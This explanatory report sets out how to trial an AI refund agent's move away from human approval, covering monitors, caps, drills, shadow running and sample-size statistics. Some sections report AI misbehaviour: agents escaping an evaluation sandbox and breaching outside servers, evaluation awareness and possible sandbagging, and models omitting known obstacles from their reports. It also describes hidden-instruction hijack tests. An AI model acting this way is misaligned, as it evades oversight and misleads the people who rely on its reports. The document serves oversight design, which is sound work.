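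In a controlled test, paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of that gap.

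Auto mode did far worse in an independent stress test. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and raised false alarms on 19.8% of the harmless ones. The testers used an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, and deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, which makes the cases harder than most real work. The results don't contradict Anthropic's, but they show how much a catch rate depends on the choice of faults, so a retailer that seeds only obvious errors will get a misleadingly high rate.

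A test can also be too easy to show what a control adds. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts to hijack agents through hidden instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average even with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review. Srivastava recommends running the same test with the control on and off to measure what the control adds.

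In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, but the published figures cover only Claude Code. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it says the original version of auto mode does not replace careful human review of such systems. For an agent that moves money, that advice is a reason to use fixed limits as well as the monitor.

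### Checking that the monitor sees everything

A monitor can detect errors only in the actions that reach it. If it catches 90% of the errors in the actions it examines, but examines only half of all actions, it will catch about 45% of all errors, assuming they are evenly spread. In the independent test of auto mode, only 160 of the 253 actions were of the kind that the classifier examines, because Claude Code allows some actions, such as edits to files inside the project, without a check.

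OpenAI discovered a gap of this kind in July 2026. Agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their closed-off environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the company's 29 October account, notes that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in those evaluations. OpenAI has since extended the monitors to every evaluation, every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every environment with tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The monitors also cover all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. They cover only part of outside customers' use.

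The system saves computing power by first checking most activity with small classifiers. These look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent reconstructs suspicious cases. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag. Any problem they miss has only a 1 in 20 chance of a second look, but the sample helps to estimate how many they miss. If the reviewer found three real problems in the 5%, there would probably be about 60 in all the unflagged activity. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer.

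OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the original incident. The replay is weaker evidence than a new case because OpenAI ran it itself and already understood the incident. In September, a model reached the internet during training. The monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's monitoring and reported gaps.

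For the retailer, coverage means testing every route by which the agent can pay a refund, which may include chat, email and a nightly job that retries failed payments. The tester puts at least one seeded fault through each route, because a monitor connected only to the chat system would miss faults in the others.

### Controls that miss the same errors

The retailer may want to add a second automated check behind the monitor. Suppose the monitor misses 30% of errors and the second check misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of errors. But if the monitor also misses every error that the second check misses, together they miss 20%. With 21 errors a month, about one would go undetected in the first case and about four in the second.

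In general, the share of errors that both controls miss cannot exceed the smaller of their two miss rates. Srivastava uses this upper limit unless there is evidence that the controls fail independently, and assumes that two controls may fail together until a test with both degraded shows otherwise. Controls often share data, software, suppliers or access credentials. For example, if a worker scans the wrong parcel and both of the retailer's checks read the resulting warehouse record, both will approve the refund.

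Anthropic's test of 1,053 dangerous commands allows a rough check, on real data, of whether people and auto mode miss the same ones. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the human testers refused only 6 of those, so both missed 110, or 10.4% of the total. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 100, and the highest possible number was 116. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. They seem to have been less helpful where auto mode failed, but they refused so few commands overall that this had little effect on the number missed by both.

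The retailer can measure the overlap by running the same 50 seeded faults through both checks and counting the ones that neither detects. It should then repeat the test with the warehouse database out of date or offline, when the checks are most likely to fail together.

### When the remaining control is a person

At the looser tier, the clerk still decides what to do with flagged refunds and reviews the daily sample. Srivastava credits a person's involvement as a control only after a test with seeded errors at a realistic workload. The test measures how many errors the reviewer catches, how quickly the reviewer catches them, and how many correct actions the reviewer rejects, because someone who blocks everything is not a useful control. If the reviewer has no power to block or reverse an action, the claim of oversight fails outright.

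Hsu and colleagues apply a similar standard to approval before an action. They look at how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether the screen shows which account or record will change. They also recommend occasionally inserting wrong proposals and intercepting them before they take effect. If reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, the agent belongs in a more autonomous tier than its settings suggest. An outside assessor can't determine whether this is happening without the organisation's approval logs.

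Yan's August 2026 experiment shows what can happen when a replacement control hands decisions back to people. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading bank transactions. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, an AI model had reviewed the actions in advance and passed 10 to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The last group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

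| Method | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Review by a model | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they stopped 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and model review was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

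Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions about what to allow were not made in advance. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 because a person approved them at the time and 15 automatically. For private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked every unwanted action without stopping a useful one. Participants reported feeling in control whichever method they used.

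In the group with model review, the model caught all the overreaching actions and passed them on to people, who then approved 46% of them. A trial that tested only the monitor would have missed this weakness.

The day was a simulation with no real money at stake. The three methods also differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show why people with standing rules approved more. Yan recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, although the original random sample gave a similar result. The study still gives the retailer a reason to count "never pay more than 100 dollars" as a replacement control, and to rely on "ask the clerk about unusual refunds" only as far as the clerk's test results justify.

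### Stopping, undoing and losing the monitor

The remaining controls matter only after something has gone wrong, so staff rarely see them work. The retailer therefore has to stage failures before the trial to test them.

| Drill | What staff do | Result the retailer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Timed stop | Revoke the agent's payment access during a run of test refunds | No payment starts more than one minute later |
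| Rollback | Cancel ten pending refunds, then try to recover ten completed payments to staff accounts | Correct balances and a record of how long each step took |
| Monitor outage | Switch the monitor off | New refunds wait for the clerk |
| Silent failure | Make the monitor report "no problem" for everything | An alarm within an hour |
| Absent reviewer | Leave a flagged refund unanswered for four hours | The refund stays unpaid and reaches a second person |

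The stop control has to cut off the agent's access, because a message asking the agent to stop works only if the agent obeys. The hourly cap limits losses before anyone reacts. If the cap is 40 refunds of up to 100 dollars each, an agent that goes wrong can pay out at most 4,000 dollars in an hour.

Rollback is less dependable for payments than for files. Staff can cancel a refund before it is sent, but once a customer has received the money, staff may have to ask for it back. Test payments to staff accounts will also make recovery look easier than it is, because an employee will return the money and a customer may not. The retailer should therefore rely more on delaying suspicious payments than on recovering them.

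A monitor that crashes is easier to handle than one that keeps running and approves everything. Yan's prototype for applying standing rules sends an action to the user when its classifier crashes, gives an invalid answer or reports low confidence. In a simulation in which users had forbidden certain kinds of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending low-confidence cases to the user cut this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Most of the failures remained because the classifier reported high confidence in wrong answers. The retailer can check for silent failures by sending the monitor one obvious seeded fault every hour, and can hold all payments if the monitor doesn't flag it.

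Under the card council's extra requirements, certain businesses must respond to the failure of a critical control by recording when the failure started and ended, finding the cause, and dealing with any security problems that arose in between. Similarly, if the monitor was down for three hours and some refunds went out during that time, the clerk should check all of them instead of the usual 10%.

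Passing a few drills still leaves doubt about how reliable a control is. Srivastava's hypothetical company passes all ten of its monitoring drills, yet the lower end of the 95% interval for its success rate is only 69%. Results also go out of date when the system changes. Srivastava proposes that each test record list the components the test depends on, so that a change requires repeating only the tests it affects. If the retailer updates the monitor's model the week before the trial, it has to seed the 50 faults again, but it can keep the result of the timed stop.

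## Keeping the earlier controls during the trial

The retailer has now tested its monitor, payment caps and stop switch, and the clerk still approves every refund. Keeping the earlier controls during the trial could mean two things. The clerk could go on approving every refund while the new controls run alongside, or the agent could pay refunds without approval while the retailer keeps the approval queue staffed and ready to switch back on.

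Keeping the approval queue in force during the trial is safer, because no refund goes out until the clerk agrees. But the trial then doesn't test the looser tier, since the agent never acts without approval. Holding the queue in reserve tests that tier because it lets the agent issue refunds without approval, though some customers will receive wrong refunds before anyone notices.

A trial that removes a check on payments should usually run first with the approval queue in force, then without it. If the monitor fails on some kind of refund that the seeded faults didn't cover, the retailer should find out while the clerk can still stop the payment. After a couple of weeks, the clerk's approvals still protect customers, but the retailer learns little more from them because the remaining questions are about payments that no person has approved. Utah also split its trial of AI prescription renewals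 into three phases.

### The cost of each design

Several designs fall between approving every action beforehand and reviewing a sample afterwards. This table compares them for 200 refunds a day, assuming each approval or review takes three minutes.

| Design | Refunds paid each day before a person looks | Clerk's time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | None | 10 hours or more |
| Delay with a veto | None, if the clerk opens every case in time | Up to 10 hours |
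| Full review afterwards | 200 | 10 hours |
| Review of 10% afterwards | 200 | 1 hour |
| No approval for a random quarter | 50 | 7 hours 45 minutes |

In the last row, the clerk approves 150 refunds and reviews 5 of the other 50 afterwards. The figures don't include time spent on refunds that the monitor holds.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the system records what the agent would do, but only the human reviewer's decision takes effect. The system has to store the agent's decision before the reviewer opens the case, or nobody can later separate the agent's judgement from the reviewer's. Comparing the two decisions is most useful when the reviewer doesn't see the agent's proposal, because a reviewer who has just read "pay 40 dollars" may accept that amount without calculating it.

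Suppose the clerk decides 700 refunds this way and disagrees with the agent on 12. A second clerk settles each case and finds that the agent was wrong in 3, the first clerk was wrong in 5, and the refund policy was unclear in 4. The retailer now has evidence about the clerk's errors as well as the agent's, and it knows which parts of the policy to rewrite. The comparison does not reveal errors that the agent and the clerk both made.

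The monitor can also run in shadow, marking the refunds it would have held without showing the marks to the clerk. If the clerk saw the marks, the clerk would check those refunds more closely than the rest, and the monitor would appear to miss fewer errors than it does.

Recording the agent's decisions live would take more effort than running it over last month's requests, but a rerun may not reproduce the decisions it would have made on the day, because agents don't always repeat themselves. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, put 42 database questions to four AI models three times each. The most consistent model gave three identical answers to 26 of the questions, and two others did so for only 11. The comparison was strict, since differently worded database queries can return the same data, and all three attempts succeeded on roughly 76% to 86% of the questions.

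Shadow running, like ordinary approval, can't show what happens after an unapproved payment. It also takes more work than ordinary approval, because the clerk has to work out some answers from scratch. It suits the start of a trial, when the new controls have not yet handled live cases. For actions too dangerous to test live, an organisation may never move past shadow running.

### A delay for vetoes

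With a veto delay, each payment waits for a fixed time, say two hours, and then goes out unless somebody stops it. The agent's decision becomes the default, but a person can still prevent an error rather than repair it later. Refunds that the monitor flags, by contrast, stay unpaid if nobody looks at them.

A week without vetoes could mean that the clerk checked every refund and agreed, or that the clerk was busy with something else. The system therefore needs to log which cases the clerk opened, and the retailer should count the unopened ones as paid without review. If the clerk opens every case, the delay saves no time compared with approval.

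A delay suits actions that are hard to undo and not urgent. It works fairly well for refunds, which often take days to reach a customer's card anyway, but badly for password resets, because a locked-out employee needs help right away and a wrong reset is easy to correct.

### Review after payment

If the clerk reviews every refund after payment, the retailer can find nearly all the errors it would have found under approval and also see their consequences. But the clerk can no longer prevent any of them, and the work still takes ten hours a day, or 300 hours over 30 days, compared with 30 hours for a 10% sample. Full review makes the most sense for actions that are rare enough to check one by one, or for the first few days after approval ends.

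A random sample estimates the error rate under conditions close to those of the permanent tier, but it is much worse at finding particular errors. If a fault affects five customers, a 10% sample has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all five. Sampling suits frequent, similar actions with small losses. Severe errors need an additional control, which for the refund agent is the daily ledger check.

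### Widening in steps

An organisation can also drop approval for some cases first and add more later. If the retailer does this for a random quarter of refunds, they should resemble the ones the clerk still approves, so a difference in complaints would probably come from the missing approval. The comparison won't show effects that appear only at full volume, such as customers learning that nobody checks small refunds. It is also slow, because at 50 refunds a day the agent would need 120 days to pay 6,000 refunds.

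A trial can also widen by raising the agent's money limit. The agent might start with refunds under 25 dollars, then move to 50 and finally to 100. The limit caps the loss from each error. But small refunds are often for single items, while larger ones may combine several items, a discount and postage, so a clean record below 25 dollars is weak evidence about a refund of 90 dollars. Each increase therefore needs its own period of observation.

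Software companies have used steps like these for years. In an article that AWS (2021) attached to its comments to NIST, Amazon engineer Clare Liguori describes how the company releases new code. A colleague must approve every change and, as part of the review, check whether the team can safely reverse it. The release is then automatic, and usually nobody watches it. Before full release, the system tries the new version alongside the old one on the smallest possible unit, such as one virtual machine. If a change causes problems in production, the system rolls it back. AWS's more recent guidance, *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies*, still recommends gradual releases to limit the effect of defects.

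Amazon also waits between steps. Graphite, which makes code-review tools, quotes the waiting times from Liguori's article. A typical release pauses for at least an hour after each single-unit stage and at least 12 hours after reaching the first group of regions. Each later group needs another pause of at least two to four hours. Teams can also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function, so that they don't mistake a period of low use for a successful test.

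Hours between steps can be enough for software because many faults quickly cause error messages or slow responses. A wrong refund may go unnoticed until a customer reads a bank statement, so the retailer needs days or weeks between steps. It can still copy the practice of requiring both a minimum time and a minimum number of cases, but it needs a separate calculation to determine whether 30 days is enough for the refund agent.

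### Keeping the old route in working order

A queue in reserve protects customers only if it still works when the retailer needs it. Weber and Taneja include a check for this in their design for handing over work. In their design, an agent that has solved the same kind of task many times turns its method into a fixed script, which is cheaper and gives the same answer every time. The script replaces the agent's slow reasoning rather than a human approver, but the problem is similar because work moves from an established method to a less proven one.

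Before evaluating a script, the system checks that the old method still runs with its current model, instructions and tools. If the check fails, the handover can't go ahead. If it passes, the script runs in shadow, and after that the script and the old method each handle some live cases. A person then reviews the differences and decides whether to authorise the script.

Even after authorisation, the script handles only the kinds of request it recognises. The old method handles the rest, so it stays in daily use, although Weber and Taneja note that it is used less as more scripts take over parts of its work. If something goes wrong, the system can limit the script to fewer kinds of request without prior approval. A retailer could do the same by sending refunds for multi-item orders back to the clerk and leaving single-item refunds with the agent.

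Weber and Taneja also want the shadow comparison to continue on a sample of cases after the handover, because a script can fail without any sign of trouble. In one of their tests, the system was asked about support tickets in the "product" category, but it searched for "product-category" and returned 0 instead of 19. It accepted 39 reworded questions in total and got only this one wrong (2.6%). It also accepted 50 questions written to be near the limits of what the scripts could handle, and got 13 of them wrong (26%).

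A small sample would find few of these errors. If the old method rechecked 5% of 1,000 requests, those 50 requests would contain one or two wrong answers at an error rate of 2.6%. Weber and Taneja propose setting the amount of sampling as a share of the money the scripts save, but acknowledge that nobody has measured how many errors this would catch.

Their live comparison can also miss such errors. It tests only whether the script is worse than the old method by more than five percentage points, so a script that gives 2.6% wrong answers can pass. A five-point margin would be useless to the retailer, whose limit for material errors is 0.5%. Weber and Taneja did not test the full handover at production scale. Their results are good evidence that checking should continue after a handover, but they don't show how much checking is enough.

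### Agents that can tell when someone is watching

An agent might behave better during a trial if it detects that it is being tested. A language model's instructions or the replies from its tools could reveal that a person must approve its next action. If the agent is more careful for that reason, the shadow phase will make it look safer than it is.

Recent models recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developers intend, but a good score is less reassuring from a model that is better at spotting tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi suspects that the new model held back on some biology tests because it recognised them. That is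 a guess, and outside testers got conflicting results on the same abilities.

Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves worse outside one. In September 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* described an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signals of being in a test. Misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Awareness of the test seems to explain only part of its good behaviour.

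In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of models that reason about how someone will grade or monitor them. The researchers argue that a model that behaved well mainly because it expected monitoring would behave well only where it expected monitoring. In real use, manual review confirmed this kind of reasoning in only about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses. These counts include only reasoning that the models wrote out, so they could be too low. The risk is probably small for an agent that pays small refunds, but nobody has measured it.

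Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still restricted the model's first internal use before making it more widely available to staff. In the card, OpenAI also warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

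Whether supervision will continue after a trial matters more than whether the agent can see it. If the agent's instructions state that staff review a random tenth of refunds, and this stays true after finalisation, the agent works under the same conditions throughout and any extra care it takes will probably last. A trial gives misleading results when visible supervision later disappears, for example when the instructions mention a 30-day trial or when full review drops to 10% the day after finalisation.

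The retailer therefore leaves the trial out of the agent's instructions. Its payment tool gives the same reply, "request submitted", whether or not a clerk has to approve the refund. Staff choose the sample only after the payments have gone out, so the agent can't tell which refunds they will review. The retailer also compares the error rate when clerks approved refunds with the rate afterwards. A sharp rise would be a warning, but with so few errors a modest rise could be chance.

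The GPT-6.2 card also states that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A refund agent with this tendency might fail to find the warehouse record, approve the return anyway, and not mention the problem. The clerk should therefore check each sampled refund against the order, warehouse and bank records rather than rely on the agent's summary.

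### The refund agent's trial design

The retailer plans two weeks of shadow running, followed by 30 days in which the agent pays refunds without approval.

| | Shadow phase | Independent phase |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days, 2,800 refunds | 30 days, 6,000 refunds |
| Who releases a payment | The clerk | The agent, unless the monitor or a cap holds it |
| What the clerk checks | Every refund, including 50 a day without seeing the agent's proposal | 20 random refunds a day after payment, plus any the monitor holds |
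| Clerk's time per day | About 11 hours 40 minutes | About 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Approval queue | In force for all refunds | In force above 100 dollars, in reserve below |

The estimate of the clerk's time in the shadow phase is based on five minutes per decision without the agent's proposal and three with it. At 50 a day, the clerk makes 700 independent decisions in two weeks.

If the agent's error rate is still about 0.35%, the 2,800 refunds will include about ten errors, and the monitor should mark about seven. Ten errors are too few to improve much on the estimate of the catch rate from the seeded faults. But the other 2,790 refunds are a good test of how often the monitor raises false alarms. If it marks 2% of them, the clerk can expect about four unnecessary holds a day in the independent phase, or 12 minutes of work.

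In the independent phase, the monitor would miss about six wrong refunds at its tested catch rate. If the clerk corrects every wrong refund the monitor holds, the errors that reach customers will cost at most 600 dollars. The retailer decides it can afford this, so it releases all refunds under 100 dollars at once instead of spending 120 days on a random quarter of them.

If something goes wrong, staff first use the stop switch, which cuts off the agent's access to payments within a minute. New refunds then wait, and the retailer has an hour to have the clerk approving them again. If 200 refunds arrive evenly over a ten-hour day, about 20 will be waiting at the end of that hour, which is an hour's work for the clerk.

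Restoring the queue within an hour is realistic only if staff can do it without rewriting software. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes making human approval a separate service outside the agent's own workflow, so that an organisation can change in one place which actions need approval. AWS describes a similar tool for software releases called a feature flag, a setting that turns off a new function without removing the release that contains it. The retailer uses such a setting to control whether refunds under 100 dollars go through the queue. Larger refunds go through the queue every day, so staff would soon notice if it broke.

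The clerk also has to stay available. The retailer saves nearly nine hours a day, but for 30 days it can use that time only for work the clerk can drop within the hour, such as updating product listings. It can't move the clerk to another job until finalisation.

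## How many actions and days a trial needs

The retailer has planned 30 days of refunds without approval, but it hasn't yet worked out whether 30 days is enough. That depends on how low an error rate it wants to demonstrate and how many of the refunds someone checks.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent gets each action wrong with probability p, and one error doesn't make another more likely. The chance of n correct actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

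(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent completes n actions without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. If the true rate were above this limit, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who reported no complications in series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

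Srivastava's limit of 13.7% for 25 blocked payments comes from a stricter version of the formula, which uses 0.025 instead of the 0.05 used here. With 0.05, the limit would be 11.3%.

The upper limit is a cautious bound on the error rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% limits can backfire when people reuse them in later calculations. If the retailer budgeted for errors at its 0.5% limit, it would set aside money for 30 wrong refunds a month, although its tests suggest about six will get past the monitor.

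### A published rule: 20 clean deployments

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) gives one of the few promotion rules that include a number. Its framework covers AI agents that write software for banks and other regulated businesses. For the most sensitive code, such as code for loan approval, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes anything and authorises the release afterwards. For other code that affects customers, the agent writes and tests alone, and a person approves the release. Internal tools go live automatically and are monitored.

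A move to a looser tier requires at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, zero anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from the compliance function. An anomaly, a security incident or a change in regulation triggers an immediate move back.

With 20 clean deployments, the upper limit on the failure rate is 13.9%. An agent that fails one time in ten would still complete 20 clean deployments about 12% of the time, and one that fails one time in 20 would do so 36% of the time. The rejection rate adds little evidence with so few cases. One rejection in 21 proposals is 4.8%, which passes, but the true rejection rate could be as high as about 21%.

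The rule also has no minimum period. In Kang's fictional timings, a customer-facing change takes about 45 minutes, so an agent could complete 20 of them in 15 hours. Because a person approved each release, the clean record partly reflects the approver's work.

The rule may be enough protection for internal tools, because 20 is only a minimum, the compliance staff can refuse a promotion, and a team can often reverse a faulty software release. But 20 would be far too few for refunds. Kang has no data from real deployments and leaves a long-term study of tier changes to future work, so there is no evidence yet on how agents promoted this way perform.

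### The refund agent's numbers

Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean actions needed for a chosen limit:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − limit)

To test its 0.5% limit on material errors, the retailer needs a sample of at least 598 refunds. The clerk reviews 20 a day, or 600 in 30 days, so the planned sample is just large enough if it contains no material errors.

Showing that the critical error rate is below the 0.05% limit takes 5,990 refunds with no critical errors. Checking a 10% sample would take about 300 days to reach that number. The retailer therefore has to check every refund for critical errors, which is the purpose of the daily ledger check. A trial of 6,000 refunds would have only ten to spare, so one quiet day would leave it short.

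These figures assume that the checks catch every error. If the ledger check caught only 70% of critical errors, it would find them in 0.035% of refunds from an agent at the 0.05% limit. The retailer would then need about 8,560 clean refunds, or 43 days. The clerk also missed errors, stopping about 76% of material ones under approval. If the clerk catches the same share in the sample, the retailer needs 787 clean reviews, or 27 a day instead of 20.

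A good agent can also fail this test. If the monitor catches real faults as often as it caught the seeded ones, about 0.1% of refunds will be wrong and still reach customers. That is a fifth of the limit, but a sample of 600 would contain at least one error about 45% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, the agent and its controls would need an error rate of about 1/58 of the limit.

The retailer can reduce this risk by allowing some errors and reviewing more refunds.

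| Errors allowed | Reviews needed | Reviews per day over 30 days | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 20 | 55% |
| 1 | About 950 | 32 | 75% |
| 2 | About 1,260 | 42 | 87% |

Allowing two errors would add about an hour a day to the clerk's work, which seems worthwhile to avoid rejecting a good agent nearly half the time. The retailer must choose the row before the trial starts, because extending the trial only after an error appears gives a bad agent extra chances to pass.

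### Why the trial also needs a minimum time

The clerk could reach 598 in three days by reviewing every refund, but three days in the middle of a month may include none of the conditions that cause the agent trouble.

Errors often come in groups. If a supplier changes its product codes, the agent may get every return from that supplier wrong until someone notices. In the extreme case, the refunds on a given day are all right or all wrong, and 30 clean days count as only 30 observations. The upper limit would then be 9.5% rather than 0.5%. For most agents, the limit falls somewhere between these two figures, and a longer trial helps more than a larger daily sample.

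When results depend on one another, a clean record can become less reassuring as it grows longer. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's beliefs when the tests may influence each other. Under some beliefs, further failure-free runs eventually lower that confidence. One possible explanation is that a very long run of successes may mean each result tends to repeat the last, in which case the later successes add little evidence of reliability. This is a worst case, but it is a good reason to spread the sample across days, products and customers.

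The trial should also resemble the period that follows it. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) warns against using a self-driving vehicle's summer record to predict its safety in winter. Similarly, a 30-day trial of an agent that issues refunds will usually include a month-end but may miss the rush of returns after Christmas. If the trial runs in September, the retailer can bring back human approval for the first weeks of January, or at least review a larger sample of refunds.

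Customers also need time to complain. If they take up to two weeks, then by day 30 only the 3,200 refunds from the first 16 days have had the full two weeks. The retailer should wait two more weeks before it finalises the change, and keep the approval queue ready to use until then.

The agent's work can change too, for example when the retailer starts selling furniture. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines how useful an old record is after such a change, using self-driving vehicles as its case. In its numerical example, 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting gave a confidence of 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raised it to about 89.9%, and more old evidence beyond that hardly helped. The example assumed 90% confidence that the new setting was no worse than the old one, and a retailer with a new product line might not have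 that confidence.

The retailer therefore ends the trial only after it has run for at least 30 days, including a month-end, and enough refunds have been checked for each limit.

Some waiting periods specify only days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, recommended 60 to 90 days and said the company might lengthen its own wait. A period in days makes sense because the aim is to slow the cycle in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. To show that a model makes few errors, Anthropic would also need a minimum number of checked actions.

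### Wald's sequential test

With a fixed sample, the retailer waits until the end even if the answer is clear much earlier. Abraham Wald developed a test that can stop after any observation. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes it as a rule for adding cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two actions. The investigator sets the acceptable risk of each wrong choice beforehand. Wald published the mathematics the same year in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

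The retailer chooses a good error rate, p₀ = 0.1%, and a bad one, p₁ = 0.5%. It accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a good agent and a 5% risk of accepting a bad one. After n reviews with d errors, it calculates a score that compares how well the two rates explain the results:

score = d × ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − d) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Each error adds 1.609 to the score and each clean refund subtracts 0.004, so one error cancels about 400 clean refunds. The agent passes when the score falls to −2.944, which is ln(0.05/0.95), and fails when it rises to +2.944. The clerk keeps reviewing while the score is between these values.

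| Errors so far | The agent passes at | The agent fails if the latest error came by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 734 reviews | – |
| 1 | 1,137 reviews | – |
| 2 | 1,539 reviews | Review 70 |
| 3 | 1,941 reviews | Review 472 |

An agent with no errors passes after 37 days at 20 reviews a day, a week later than under the zero-error rule. But an agent with a true error rate of 0.1% fails about 5% of the time instead of 45%. Such an agent needs about 1,100 reviews on average, compared with about 1,830 for a fixed sample with the same two risks. Two errors in the first 70 reviews would end the trial within four days.

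Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, draws the test as two parallel lines on a chart of the running error count, and points out a danger in using only the upper line. During a long good period, the count falls so far below that line that a lot of bad work can get through before the count reaches it. If the retailer kept one continuous score and ignored the lower line, which marks a pass, the agent could make six errors in a row after 2,000 clean reviews without failing. The retailer should start a new count each time the agent passes.

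The test is also useful for monitoring people. The encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test* cites work by Spiegelhalter and colleagues showing that the test could have helped identify the British doctor Harold Shipman as a murderer well before the authorities did.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge, a quality-control statistician in the Bell telephone system, published a factory inspection plan with no final pass or fail decision. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes the rules. An inspector checks every item until i in a row are free of defects, then checks only a random fraction f. If a sampled item is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every item until i in a row are again free of defects.

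For an error rate p, with q = 1 − p, the average number of items in each stage and the overall share inspected are:

- Full inspection: u = (1 − qⁱ) ÷ (p × qⁱ)
- Sampling: v = 1 ÷ (f × p)
- Share inspected: F = (u + f × v) ÷ (u + v) = f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × qⁱ)
- Errors left after correction: p × (1 − F)

The retailer could require 100 clean refunds in a row and then sample 10%.

| Agent's error rate | Refunds per round of full approval | Refunds per round of sampling | Share inspected | Error rate after correction |
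|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 | 10,000 | 10.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 130 | 2,000 | 15.5% | 0.42% |
| 2% | 327 | 500 | 45.6% | 1.09% |

The clerk's workload rises automatically when the agent makes more errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, the retailer would return to full approval about every ten days, usually for less than a day. At 2%, it would do so after two and a half days of sampling.

A run of 100 clean refunds is weak evidence about the agent's error rate, because an agent with a 0.5% error rate gets through 100 in a row 61% of the time. Dodge's plan instead limits the average error rate of the refunds that go out. With these settings, that average never exceeds about 1.1%, however bad the agent is, because a very bad agent stays under full inspection almost all the time. To meet its 0.5% limit, the retailer would have to require about 220 clean refunds in a row instead of 100.

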